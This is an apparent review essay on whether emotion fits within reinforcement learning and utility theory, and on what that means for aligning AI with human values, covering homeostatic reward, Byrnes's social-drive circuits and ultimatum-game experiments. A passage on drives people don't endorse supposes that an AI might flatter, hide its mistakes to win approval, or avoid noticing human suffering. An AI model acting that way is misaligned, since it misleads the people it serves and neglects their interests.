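The temporal-difference equation does not specify where the reward r comes from. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, note that an animal's reward signal always comes from its own nervous system, so it can reflect the state of the body as well as outside events. Critics who call reward external are therefore describing engineers' usual practice, not a limit of the theory.

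Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, show how a body can produce reward. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a set point, its ideal level. The animal's "drive" is its distance from the set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive. In the simplest version, with one quantity h, a set point h* and an outcome that adds k:

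r = |h* − h| − |h* − (h + k)|

Suppose the set point is 10 and a meal adds 4. The meal takes an animal at level 4 from 6 below the set point to 2 below, so the reward is 4. The same meal takes an animal at level 9 from 1 below the set point to 3 above, so the reward is −2. An outcome therefore has no reward independent of the state of the animal's body.

Food is generally more rewarding to a hungrier animal, but in this simple version the meal is worth 4 at both level 4 and level 5. Keramati and Gutkin fix this by making drive rise faster than distance. For example, if drive is the square of the distance, the meal is worth 36 − 4 = 32 at level 4 and 25 − 1 = 24 at level 5.

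They also prove that an animal that maximises reward defined in this way keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided that later rewards count for less. Without this condition, the animal would have no reason to avoid starving as long as it ate afterwards. Going from the ideal level of 10 down to 2 and back gives rewards of −8 and 8, which total 0 if both count equally, the same as for staying at 10. If the second reward counts for 10% less, the total is −0.8, so staying at 10 is better.

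The model also accounts for responses to needs that haven't arisen yet. In one experiment, animals received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared, because the animals had learned to warm up when they received the signal. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent that earned reward by staying near its set point learned the same response.

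Researchers have since extended the approach to long-term eating, in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, and to the appetite for salt. The salt paper, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, notes that the vast majority of reinforcement-learning theories don't deal with the bodily origins of reward. So the critics are right about most of these theories, but wrong if they think the omission is unavoidable.

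### Emotions as a shortcut

Some researchers connect emotion with the estimate V instead of the error δ. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview published in November 2025, Patel asked Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, what emotions correspond to in machine learning. Sutskever answered that they should be "some kind of a value function thing". He was thinking of a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and became extremely bad at making decisions. He suggested that emotions might modulate the human value function in some way that evolution has hardcoded.

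A value function is useful because it gives feedback before the final outcome. A chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong without finishing the game. Without a value function, a language model training on a long problem learns nothing until it has proposed a solution and received a grade. Sutskever thinks that emotions are simple compared with what people learn, and that this is why they still work fairly well in a world very different from the one they evolved in. But he added later in the interview that anything you can do with a value function, you can also do without one, only more slowly.

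Given these remarks, a system with enough time and computing power might be able to do without emotion, but only if something else supplies the final grade. The rules do this in chess, and an automatic test can do it for a programming task. Nothing comparable exists for grading a friendship or a career, and if people judge these partly by how they feel about them, feelings belong in r as well as in V. Sutskever was also discussing how efficiently models learn, not where their goals should come from.

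Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, applied a similar idea to alignment. He thinks utility functions define human values poorly because they treat preferences as black boxes, but he builds his alternative from reinforcement learning. On his account, a value is a concept that groups situations in which a person has been rewarded, so that she comes to care about them for their own sake. The pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to the concept encodes, at least in part, how much future reward the brain expects.

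Sotala's evidence is that feelings change and spread the way estimates of value should. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but when they are short of salt they both want and like them. Someone who is afraid of snakes may start refusing trips to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest one. In the same way, a learning program passes the value of a situation back to the situations that lead to it.

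### Having room for emotion and representing it

Defenders are right that the mathematics doesn't exclude emotion. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't guarantee that the outcomes in a particular dataset include a person's guilt or sore back. A chatbot's reward model can reflect a reader's humiliation only to the extent that the text or people's choices between texts show signs of it.

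If theorists may describe outcomes in any way, they can add regret whenever someone's choices look inconsistent, and no choice could ever count against the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two responses. Some theorists limit what the description of an outcome may include, for instance to things a person could reasonably care about. Others accept that the theory excludes no choices and use it only to organise what is known about a person's beliefs and desires.

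For alignment, a better safeguard would be evidence of the regret that is independent of the choice, such as what the person says, how she looks or how her body reacts. Without it, a system could explain the same choices by regret, fear of risk or a misunderstanding of the odds, and each would call for different help. But a defender who accepts this has agreed to collect data about emotion, which is much of what the moderate critics want.

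### What one number leaves out

Even a utility function that fits all of a person's choices leaves out how good or bad she finds things. Suppose two people rank holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff in the same order, with Cardiff first, and agree about every gamble among them. The same utilities, say 0, 0.75 and 1, then fit both people. But one may love the idea of going to Cardiff, while the other dislikes all three options and Cardiff the least. The utilities don't capture this difference because the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, whereas a feeling has valence, meaning that it is actually pleasant or unpleasant. Developers could record the feeling in the description of each holiday, but they couldn't recover it from the utilities.

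People can also choose things they don't enjoy. Sotala cites research that distinguishes wanting from liking, which depend on separate brain processes. In one test, children point to either a tray with two treats or a tray with five, and they receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five even though they understand the rule. An observer who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

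Unlike utility, the temporal-difference error has a sign, so it separates good from bad. But it also reduces many different emotions to a single number. Broekens thinks this is correct because all emotions share one currency, and there is no separate "money joy" and "holiday joy". But suppose Ana fears her violent uncle, and Ben despises the same uncle for cheating their grandmother. Ana's fear fits the theory well as the anticipation of something worse. Ben's contempt is also negative, but it doesn't have to anticipate anything, and the size of an error can't represent the fact that his contempt is about dishonesty. Even two numbers may be too few, since Moerland and colleagues report that anger and disgust are hard to distinguish in theories that place emotions on scales such as valence and arousal.

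Broekens acknowledges several such limits. Anger and guilt require a sense of who is responsible, which standard reinforcement learning doesn't provide. He excludes rage, startle and disgust at a foul taste because they are hardwired reactions, and surprise because it is neither good nor bad in itself. The theory also doesn't yet cover music, humour or mood. He gives reasons for these exclusions, but the exclusions make the claim that all emotions are prediction errors less impressive, since it holds partly because of how he defines emotion.

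A designer could add the missing information, such as who caused a loss and whether it was deliberate, to the learner's description of its situation. The emotional detail would then be in s and not in δ, and the learner would have it only if someone had put it there, as with the outcomes in a utility function.

Which details a designer keeps depends on the purpose. In *Grounding Insight*, a recent application of the theory, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) gave a simulated cleaning robot a signal to show human teachers that it was learning even while it failed. The signal averages the size of the last few errors and ignores their sign, so a pleasant surprise counts the same as a disappointment of the same size. This makes sense for showing how much a robot has learned, but it would be useless for finding out what anyone likes.

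Another problem is that an error measures change, so if emotions are errors, people will feel little about the things they are sure of, however much they value them. A healthy woman who expects to stay healthy gets no joy from it on an ordinary day, because r + γV(s′) is what she expected. A system that inferred her values from her joy would rank an unexpected discount above being able to walk.

Grief raises the opposite difficulty. A widower who has known for a year that his wife is dead has nothing left to learn from her empty chair at breakfast, but seeing it may still hurt every morning. Broekens could say that imagining her there produces new errors, or that lasting sorrow is a mood and not an emotion. The first answer is plausible for some mornings. The second excludes lasting sorrow from the theory, although it is one of the clearest signs of what a person values.

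### Which rewards are worth having

Even if all these gaps were filled, the theory would describe how a learner pursues its rewards but give no standard for judging whether they are worth pursuing. If r is high when other people suffer, the same equation yields a sadist's joy and, when the victim escapes, his disappointment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to expected utility theory for the same reason.

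The theory can identify some mistaken emotions. A man terrified of a harmless dog expects a bite that won't come, so his prediction is wrong and experience can correct it. But if Ben despises people with foreign accents and finds their company unpleasant, he may predict his own displeasure perfectly. On D'Arms and Jacobson's view his contempt can still be unfitting, but it appears in the equation only as a low value of r.

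Joy can even accompany learning that has gone wrong. Broekens and a colleague simulated agents that underestimated risk. These agents showed less "fear" and more intense "joy" than realistic ones, and they kept gambling. Bodily rewards can mislead too. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a food will satisfy a need, and that very tasty food can therefore cause overeating. Sutskever likewise thinks hunger guides people badly where food is abundant.

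Homeostasis also doesn't determine how much the body's needs should count. Giving blood moves the donor's body away from its set points, so the formula treats it as a punishment, and a hunger strike as a worse one. Defenders can add a term for helping a stranger or for political freedom and let it outweigh the loss, but the mathematics doesn't determine how large that term should be. Someone would have to find that out from the donor by watching what she does, asking her why, or learning how she feels about it.

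## The proposal to model the brain systems that produce human motives

Some researchers propose modeling the brain systems that produce human motives, such as a blood donor's wish to help a stranger. They agree with the critics that alignment research has neglected emotion, and with the defenders that reinforcement learning can describe it. They think the missing piece is an account of how the brain turns hunger, loneliness or a friend's pain into reward. An AI system could use such an account as a starting guess about what people want, or designers could copy parts of it into the system's own reward function. These uses need separate arguments, because including rage in a system's model of people is not by itself a reason to include it in the system's reward function.

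### Mammalian motives as a starting point

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, imagine a household robot that serves the family pet for dinner because it has correctly inferred that the animal is nutritious but missed that the family values it as a companion. Any system that infers values from behaviour must start with some assumptions. Sarma and Hay argue that better assumptions would let it learn from fewer examples and so make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

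Suppose a robot doesn't know whether a cat is a pet or food, and then sees the family pay for an operation on it. If families do this for half of their pets but only 5% of the animals they plan to eat, a robot that began at 50% should be 91% sure that the cat is a pet. One that began at 95%, because it knew how readily people form attachments to animals, should be 99.5% sure. The first robot would need to see a second operation to reach 99%. But the higher starting estimate helps only if the assumption behind it is right. If it is wrong, the robot will need more evidence to correct its mistake than if it had begun at 50%.

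Sarma and Hay divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they use the work of Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems that all mammals share.

| System | What it does | How it usually feels |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Drives exploration and supports the other systems | Good or bad, depending on what prompts it |
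| Rage | Directs the animal against a particular threat | Bad, though victory can feel good |
| Fear | Makes the animal freeze, then flee | Bad |
| Lust | Leads to courtship and mating | Bad if unsatisfied |
| Care | Produces tenderness towards offspring and loved ones | Very good |
| Panic/grief | Responds to separation from others | Very painful |
| Play | Builds bonds and teaches skills | Good |

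These systems lie mostly below the cortex, in regions that differ less between species than the cortex does. Sarma and Hay suggest that an AI could start from these systems and learn the rest from literature, films and news. They don't claim that the systems themselves amount to human values.

They also hope that many conflicts between cultures would then look less deep. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, one may like spice and the other noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both. This works when people want different things that are compatible, but it doesn't help two parents who want the last place at the same school, because their motives are already identical.

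Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, offer another version of the division, with three categories: the rewards that all mammals share, human elaborations of those rewards, such as storytelling and gift-giving, and the results of deliberation and culture. This is an improvement because it allows for innate motives that only people have.

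Sarma, Hay and Safron also worry that the underlying science may not hold up. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), they call for a joint effort to replicate the findings that a model of human values would rest on. One dispute they want settled concerns the table above. Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that much of the research on innate emotions relies on questionable interpretations and unreliable methods, and that people construct emotions largely through social inference. If she is right, a system that started from the seven categories might be confident in a wrong account of human emotions.

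None of these papers turns the seven systems into a reward function or tests whether a learner that starts from them learns faster. As a test, Sarma and Hay suggest applying inverse reinforcement learning to videos of people and of other mammals and comparing the inferred goals.

### A learner and a fixed teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, proposes a specific mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest version of a paper he first posted in 2024. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. In *Two subsystems*, part of his online introduction to brain-like AI, he says it makes up more than 90% of the brain and "learns from scratch", like a neural network that starts with random settings. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the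 hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which hold the innate drives and send the rewards that the rest of the brain learns from.

This division makes it hard to explain how fixed circuits respond to learned concepts. A brainstem circuit can detect sugar on the tongue because the nerves from the tongue are in the same place in everybody. But suppose Mira sees her friend Tom burn his hand on a pan. Her concepts of Tom, of friendship and of hot pans are patterns that her cortex built up during her life. Nothing marks what each pattern represents, and her genes couldn't have specified which neurons would represent it. Yet Tom's accident upsets her, so something must connect the learned patterns to the fixed circuits. Cognitive scientists call this kind of difficulty the symbol grounding problem.

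Byrnes builds his solution from four components, starting with crude innate detectors. The brainstem has its own visual system that picks out simple patterns, such as a spider's scuttling or the layout of a face. Other detectors respond to voices and to the way people walk. Byrnes proposes that all the detectors for people trigger the same signal in the steering subsystem, which means roughly "I am thinking of a person".

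The next components are predictors, small groups of neurons that learn to anticipate the steering subsystem's reactions. Each uses activity in the cortex to predict whether a certain reaction will follow, and adjusts when the prediction is wrong. After a few frights, the thought of a spider is enough to predict a racing heart, and the prediction can itself set off the reaction. This is why people flinch when told there is a spider behind them. In the same way, the person signal can come on when Mira merely thinks about Tom.

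The steering subsystem also controls attention and the speed of learning. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about a pop singer, the brain shouldn't learn to fear the singer. According to Byrnes, the brainstem forces attention onto the spider and lets the relevant predictor learn only while attention is on what the eyes can see.

The last component detects other people's feelings. Whenever Mira has hurt herself, her cortex has represented a feeling of pain while her brainstem registered the actual pain, and a predictor has learned to connect the two. Normally the cortex's representation of how her body feels has to match the signals coming from her body. Byrnes suggests that the person signal loosens this constraint for a fraction of a second, so that the representation fits the rest of her thoughts, which are about Tom and his hand. The predictor responds as it would to her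 own pain, but because the person signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the result as someone else's displeasure, without the hypothalamus needing a concept of Tom or of a burn.

Yoshida and Man's simulated agents did something similar when they inferred a partner's hunger from what their own expressions had meant. Byrnes adds that the brain must keep other people's feelings apart from its own reactions to them. For example, someone with a tyrannical boss has one predictor that is trained on what she sees and makes her tense when the boss walks in. Another, trained on her own bodily feelings, responds when the boss looks tense.

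### Four social rewards

A further circuit turns the other person's apparent feeling into reward. Byrnes draws it as a diagram, but it amounts roughly to a product:

social reward ≈ f × a × p

Here p is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is the observer's momentary arousal, which reflects how much is at stake with this person. If Tom is in pain, with p = −0.8, and Mira's arousal is 0.5, her reward is −0.4 if he is a friend (f = 1) and +0.4 if he is an enemy (f = −1). Unlike the fixed weight that Yoshida and Man gave the partner's need, the weight in Byrnes's circuit varies with the person and the moment, and it can be positive or negative.

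In *Social drives 1*, a follow-up post, Byrnes sorts the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about the observer.

| | Tom isn't thinking about Mira | Tom is thinking about Mira |
|---|---|---|
| **Mira sees him as a friend** | Sympathy: his pain feels bad to her | Approval: his gratitude feels good, and his annoyance would feel bad |
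| **Mira sees him as an enemy** | Schadenfreude: his pain feels good to her | Provocation: his anger at her feels good |

Suppose Tom burns himself, unaware that Mira is in the room. Sympathy makes the sight unpleasant for her, so she runs the cold tap for him, and her discomfort fades as his pain eases. Tom then looks up at her, relieved. Eye contact is one of the things that switches on the person signal and raises arousal, so the circuit is especially active just when Tom's feelings are about her. His gratitude therefore rewards her strongly. Byrnes thinks this is why people often feel better after helping than before anything went wrong, which relief alone wouldn't explain. On his account, the brain also needs no separate circuit for wanting to be liked.

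If Mira and Tom have fallen out badly, the same burn rewards her. She laughs, he glares at her, and his anger rewards her again, so she may say something worse.

In Byrnes's account, values are learned from these rewards. He distinguishes an innate drive, which is a circuit, from a desire, which is a learned concept that became attractive because it was active just before a reward. After enough episodes like the one at the tap, Mira may want Tom to be well for its own sake. This is close to Sotala's view of values as concepts that group rewarding situations, but Byrnes also tries to explain where the rewards come from.

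### Evidence and conjecture

Byrnes says his confidence falls as the paper goes on. He regards the innate detectors, the predictors and the division into two subsystems as solid. He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the reading of feelings, but calls the particular social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best".

A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk lists several findings that fit the theory. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if those regions held many specialised rules while the cortex repeated a general-purpose design. Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and increases social contact afterwards, and David Anderson's laboratory found another that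 helps control mating.

Songbirds provide evidence that a brain can reward itself for meeting a learned standard, not just for getting a fixed stimulus such as food. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out closer to the remembered song or further from it. These error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate.

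These findings support the general outline by showing that the hypothalamus shapes social behaviour and that rewards can depend on learned content, but other theories could also explain both facts. Nobody has found the neurons that Byrnes's proposal requires for the person signal or for telling friends from enemies, and he guesses that they are somewhere in the hypothalamus. He cites experiments in which rats freed a trapped rat only if they were friendly towards it, but he admits that a simpler mechanism, such as a reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak, might explain this.

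The theory predicts that the person signal lies downstream of the brainstem's face detector, so researchers could trace the detector's connections and test the candidates one at a time. It also implies that people with weak arousal responses, such as thrill-seekers, should tend to care more about status relative to compassion, because only strong stimuli such as eye contact would set off the circuit. Byrnes hasn't checked this second prediction and doesn't consider it a strong one.

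### Copying the mechanism into an AI

Byrnes wants to understand social instincts mainly so that designers can give an AI good motives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too. He says no one has yet worked out what code would give them such motives.

His proposal is meant for AIs that learn continually from rewards, as brains do. He doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence, although their progress has made that doubt harder to sustain. According to Asterisk, his model has little relevance to AI safety if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence. That seems right about building an AI's motives, but the model could still help developers understand people. For example, a rater may prefer a chatbot's flattering reply because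 it seems to show approval, and developers who understood the drive for approval could look for its effects in their data.

If Byrnes is broadly right, each side in the dispute over neglect is partly right. Emotion fits within reinforcement learning, as defenders say, but it does so because of the detailed content of the reward function, which the general theory does not specify.

### Drives that people don't endorse

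Knowing where a motive comes from doesn't show that it is worth having. Byrnes points out that sympathy on its own would favour slipping antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks against their wishes, or putting those people into a machine that gives them pleasant illusions. Most people reject these things, and he attributes this largely to the wish for approval, which makes them care about what others would object to.

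Sympathy also gives people a reason to avoid noticing others' pain. The reward depends on how others seem to be doing, so Mira can relieve her discomfort by helping Tom, by thinking about something else, or by persuading herself that he is fine. People also escape this discomfort by coming to see those who suffer as enemies, as unimportant or as less than human. Byrnes finds it puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to suffering. An AI with the same drive might learn to avoid news of human suffering, and a very capable one would probably be better than people at finding excuses. A drive for approval can also go wrong, since flattery and hiding mistakes can win approval as well as kindness can.

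Spite raises a similar problem, because it comes from the same circuit as compassion. A designer could fix f at a positive value so that the AI treats everyone as a friend. Byrnes thinks that such an AI could still oppose bullies, out of sympathy for their victims. But in his mechanism, an observer uses its own feelings to recognise those of others, so an AI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in people. He suspects that designers may have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

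A system that only learns about people faces a different problem. It has to represent their spite accurately, because spite affects what they do, and then decide whether to help them act on it. Knowing how the brain produces spite can't settle that decision. If Mira asks an assistant to help her humiliate Tom, a complete model of her hypothalamus would explain the request without showing whether she would still endorse it next week.

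Culture may also determine most of what people value. People who want approval tend to value whatever their friends and heroes admire, which could be honesty, ruthlessness or a style of clothing. People with much the same innate drives have defended slavery and campaigned against it. If culture has this much influence, the drives explain why people adopt values but not, for the most part, which ones they adopt. A system would have to learn those from what people say and do, as it does now. Sarma and Hay could reply that this is why they included culture in their division. But the more culture contributes, the less a system gains by starting from the mammalian part.

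### Defining human values by evolution

The forum post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes using biology to define human values as well as to explain them. It offers an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The post objects that nobody knows whether extrapolating people's wishes this way would produce a single answer. It would define "human values" as the preferences about outcomes that evolution gave humans as a social species, from a liking for flowers and temperatures of around 24°C to a sense of fairness.

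One advantage of the definition is that it gives AI researchers, human or artificial, something they can investigate by experiment. It also allows a preference to be mistaken when it is badly suited to present conditions, as the taste for sugar is where sugar is cheap. It doesn't require a complete ranking either. Evolved intuitions firmly rule out killing everyone but give much less guidance on how to balance individual freedom against social cohesion, so many different utility functions are compatible with them. The post concedes that much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible stories that are hard to test, and it presents the field as a starting point for research.

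The main criticism is that evolution also gave people ambition, a taste for dominance and a preference for their own group. Concern for all human beings developed late and unevenly, so an AI that took its values from human evolution might well learn tribalism. Limiting the definition to what almost everyone shares doesn't solve this, since favouring one's own group is very common. One could argue that the group must now include the whole species, because wars between nuclear powers threaten everyone, but this argument relies on reasoning about present circumstances and wouldn't hold wherever one group could safely dominate another.

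*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines how the evolutionary objection to sentimentalism bears on alignment. The objection makes it awkward to treat a preference as correct just because it evolved.

The forum post has this problem when it discusses machines. It argues that giving moral weight to an AI is a mistake, because moral intuitions evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, and that the mistake could be fatal if the AI were powerful. That danger might be a good reason for caution. But someone who believes that all suffering matters needn't give up that belief on learning that it evolved for other purposes, any more than adoptive parents need to love their child less because parental love evolved to protect biological offspring.

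The post itself relies on something like Yudkowsky's idea when evolved preferences no longer suit people's circumstances. In its example, AIs consider whether to respect the craving for sugar, the preferences people would have if they had evolved in a world of supermarkets, or some compromise. The post proposes that the AIs discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. Many hard choices about AI will arise in conditions that nobody evolved for, so this exception may cover most of the cases the definition was meant to settle.

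## Whether emotion carries information about value that rewards and choices do not

Defenders of utility and reward disagree with their more moderate critics about whether people's feelings help to predict what they do, once their payoffs and expectations are known. If Broekens's theory is right, feelings should add little to the prediction. Psychologists have tested this mainly with external rewards, namely small sums of money.

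### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if she rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. But *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* reports that people often reject offers below 40% of the total, although they almost always accept fair ones. They reject far fewer low offers when they think they are playing against a computer, so researchers usually treat rejection as a way of punishing the proposer.

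In 2021, Joseph Heffner, Jae-Young Son and Oriel FeldmanHall published four experiments with 1,016 people that used the game to separate money from feeling. In each round of the first experiment, participants guessed how much of a dollar the proposer would offer, then marked how they expected to feel about that amount on a grid with axes for valence and arousal. After seeing the actual offer, they marked how they felt and then accepted or rejected the offer.

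Subtracting expectations from outcomes gives a prediction error for money and for each axis of the grid. A participant who expects 35 cents and gets 20 has a money error of −15 cents. If she expected to feel mildly pleased, at +40 on the pleasantness axis, but feels displeased, at −60, her valence error is −100.

### Unexpected displeasure and unexpected money

In the first experiment, 364 participants made 20 decisions each. Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall divided each kind of error by its typical size so that they could compare cents with distances on a grid, then estimated how strongly each kind predicted rejection. The coefficient was −1.92 for valence and −1.10 for money. Both are negative because people rejected more offers when they felt worse, or received less, than they had expected.

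These estimates imply that a typical participant whose predictions were all correct has a 7% chance of rejecting the offer. The chance rises to 35% if the offer feels one unit worse than she expected, but only to 19% if it pays one unit less than she expected. Unexpectedly high arousal also made rejection more likely, with a smaller coefficient of 0.53.

A second, preregistered experiment with 228 people gave the same ranking. Some rounds left out the questions about feelings, and the researchers found no sign that asking these questions had weakened the effect of money.

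In the third experiment, 73 people came to a laboratory and played a variant in which the responder sometimes had two options that paid her the same. For example, if the proposer kept $9 and offered her $1, she might choose between accepting and cutting the proposer's share to $1, getting $1 either way. In other rounds she could either raise her own share to $9 or swap the two shares, getting $9 either way. Someone who cared only about her own money would be indifferent between the two options in each pair. Unexpected displeasure predicted both cutting (−1.26) and swapping (−0.97), but no better than unexpected money did, and arousal had no detectable effect.

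Kim, Bong and colleagues (2024), in *Prosocial emotions predict individual differences in economic decision-making during ultimatum game*, ran a similar study online with 476 people. They predicted acceptance instead of rejection, so their coefficients are positive (0.91 for valence and 0.60 for money). They also asked people how much control they felt over their emotion. People were somewhat more likely to reject an offer when they felt less in control than expected (0.21).

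These averages hide large differences between people. Kim and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the participants into four groups by how their emotions changed as the offers became fairer, then estimated the coefficients for each group.

| Participants' emotion ratings | People | Money error | Valence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed low | 115 | 0.15 (not significant) | 1.40 |
| Stayed in the middle | 147 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
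| Stayed high | 112 | 0.89 | 0.21 (not significant) |
| Rose with the offers | 102 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

Only displeasure predicted decisions among people whose ratings stayed low, and only money did among those whose ratings stayed high. A system that learned one pair of weights for everybody would misjudge both groups. Kim and colleagues don't know whether the groups reflect lasting traits or passing states. The stakes were also tiny. Each dollar in the game was worth one cent, so rejecting a typical unfair offer cost less than a cent. People might pay less attention to their displeasure if acting on it cost them a week's wages.

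Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the opposite ranking in *Distinct neural computations scale the violation of expected reward and emotion*, which asked 43 people the same kinds of questions while they played the game in a brain scanner. The coefficient was −3.93 for money and −1.54 for valence, and money ranked higher among both men and women. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to show that feelings don't always outweigh money. Valence still contributed independently, as in the other studies.

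The balance may also depend on a person's mental health. In the fourth experiment by Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall, 146 of the 351 participants scored high enough on a questionnaire to count as at risk of depression. They relied on unexpected money about as much as the others did, but less than half as much on unexpected displeasure (−0.94 against −2.08). Kim and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern well, because valence still had the larger coefficient even though their participants' average depression score was in the moderately severe range.

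### Whether money and fairness could explain the effect

The errors for valence and money were strongly correlated (0.80 within individuals in the first experiment), so the analysis had to separate the effects of two measures that mostly changed together. Valence predicted punishment better than money only when both were measured as errors. When Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall left out expectations and used only what people received and what they felt, money was the better predictor.

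One possible explanation is that a participant's guess about an offer has little to do with whether she will accept it. Subtracting the guess from the offer, which is a good predictor on its own, would then produce a worse one. The valence error might partly reflect the size of the offer, since people feel worse about low offers.

This can't be the whole explanation, however. Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall also ran an analysis that included people's expectations alongside the errors. The expected offer plus the money error equals the actual offer, so this analysis controlled for the offer itself. Unexpected displeasure still helped to predict rejection, although arousal no longer did.

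Defenders could object that the competing utility models were too simple. These models let each extra cent count for less than the one before, but they considered only the responder's own money, and none of them included a taste for fairness. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a well-known way of adding one in 1999. For a responder who gets less than the proposer, it is:

U = own money − α × (proposer's money − own money)

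Here α is how much she minds having less. If α is 0.5, an offer of 20 cents out of a dollar has a utility of 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.60 = −0.10. Rejecting an offer has a utility of 0, so she rejects this one. She accepts an offer of 30 cents, which has a utility of 0.10.

A term like this would probably have made the competing models much better, but it's unlikely to explain the whole effect. The two shares always added up to a dollar and the responder was never offered more than half, so with α at 0.5 the formula simplifies to 2 × own money − 0.5. In this game, a simple taste for fairness therefore amounts to a stronger response to the offer, which the analysis with expectations could already represent. A more complicated taste, such as a sharp dislike of offers below 40 cents, might explain more.

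The third experiment is harder to explain by fairness. A responder who dislikes inequality has a reason to cut the proposer's $9 to $1, but no reason to swap their shares when she could instead give them both $9. Some people did swap, and their displeasure helped predict it. A defender would have to add a taste for revenge, and perhaps more. Murphy, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic modulation of inequality aversion in human interpersonal negotiations*, found that acceptance depended on the proposer's facial expression as well as the amount offered.

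A utility function with enough terms for motives such as revenge might make ratings of feeling redundant, and these experiments don't rule that out. But estimating one person's taste for revenge would take many of her choices, whereas a single rating shows how she felt about an offer. She can also report that she minds an insulting offer even when she can't refuse it, in which case taking it reveals nothing. *Electrophysiological correlates of why humans deviate from rational decision‐making* compared the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the recipient must take whatever the proposer gives. Higher offers felt better, and nothing else had a significant effect on valence.

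Another reason for doubt is that participants rated each offer just before responding to it, so someone who had already decided to reject it might have rated it unpleasant for that reason. The third experiment makes this less likely, because participants rated the offer before they knew which two options they would have. Hoping for a chance to punish the proposer could still have affected their ratings.

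### Felt outcomes or prediction errors

Even if feelings add information, that information may not come from prediction errors. When Vollberg and Cikara reanalysed the 2021 data on the ultimatum game, they found that how good or bad people felt after an offer predicted choices better than the prediction error did. Their *Affective Prediction Errors in Intergroup Aggression* (2023) had linked such errors to aggression between groups in three preregistered studies with 2,764 people.

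The two explanations differ when people feel the same but had expected to feel differently. For example, two responders might both rate an offer's pleasantness at −50, when one had expected +50 and the other −40. If errors drive rejection, the first should be much more likely to reject, because her error is −100 and the other's is only −10. If the actual feeling drives rejection, they should be equally likely to reject. The check that added expectations can't decide between these explanations, because expected feeling plus the error equals the actual feeling. The error may have predicted rejection only because, combined with expectations, it recovered how people felt.

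Vollberg and colleagues raise the same problem for a later study by Heffner, FeldmanHall and others. When that study's analysis included outcomes and prediction errors together, money received and unexpected money both predicted behaviour. For feelings, only the outcome, meaning the reported feeling itself, predicted behaviour. Vollberg and colleagues add that a reported feeling may already include some disappointment. A responder may rate 30 cents as unpleasant because she hoped for 50, in which case the outcome and the error can't be fully separated.

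This is a bigger problem for a theory of how people learn than for alignment. If people learn from how an outcome feels, rather than from how that feeling differs from what they expected, feelings still carry information. An AI system could also collect that information more easily, because it would need to ask people only how they felt.

Defenders can find more support in studies that try to calculate feelings from payoffs. In one of the studies in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, a model based on rewards, prediction errors and comparisons with what people could have received accounted for 86% of the variation in their ratings of their feelings after outcomes. The rewards contributed far more than the prediction errors, which fits poorly with Broekens's theory. The preprint *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive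 Emotional Valence* argues the opposite.

Whichever is right, the 86% suggests that a record of payoffs explains most of valence in simple learning tasks. This may not hold for unfair offers, because people also react to the person who made the offer.

### Separate brain signals

*Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors* (Heffner, Frömer and colleagues, 2025) recorded electrical activity in the brain while people learned how others would treat them. Participants' errors in predicting their feelings were associated with their choices when they knew little about how a partner would behave. One brain response, the feedback-related negativity, mostly tracked errors in predicting money. Another, the P3b, tracked errors in predicting feelings more consistently and was linked to people's subsequent choices.

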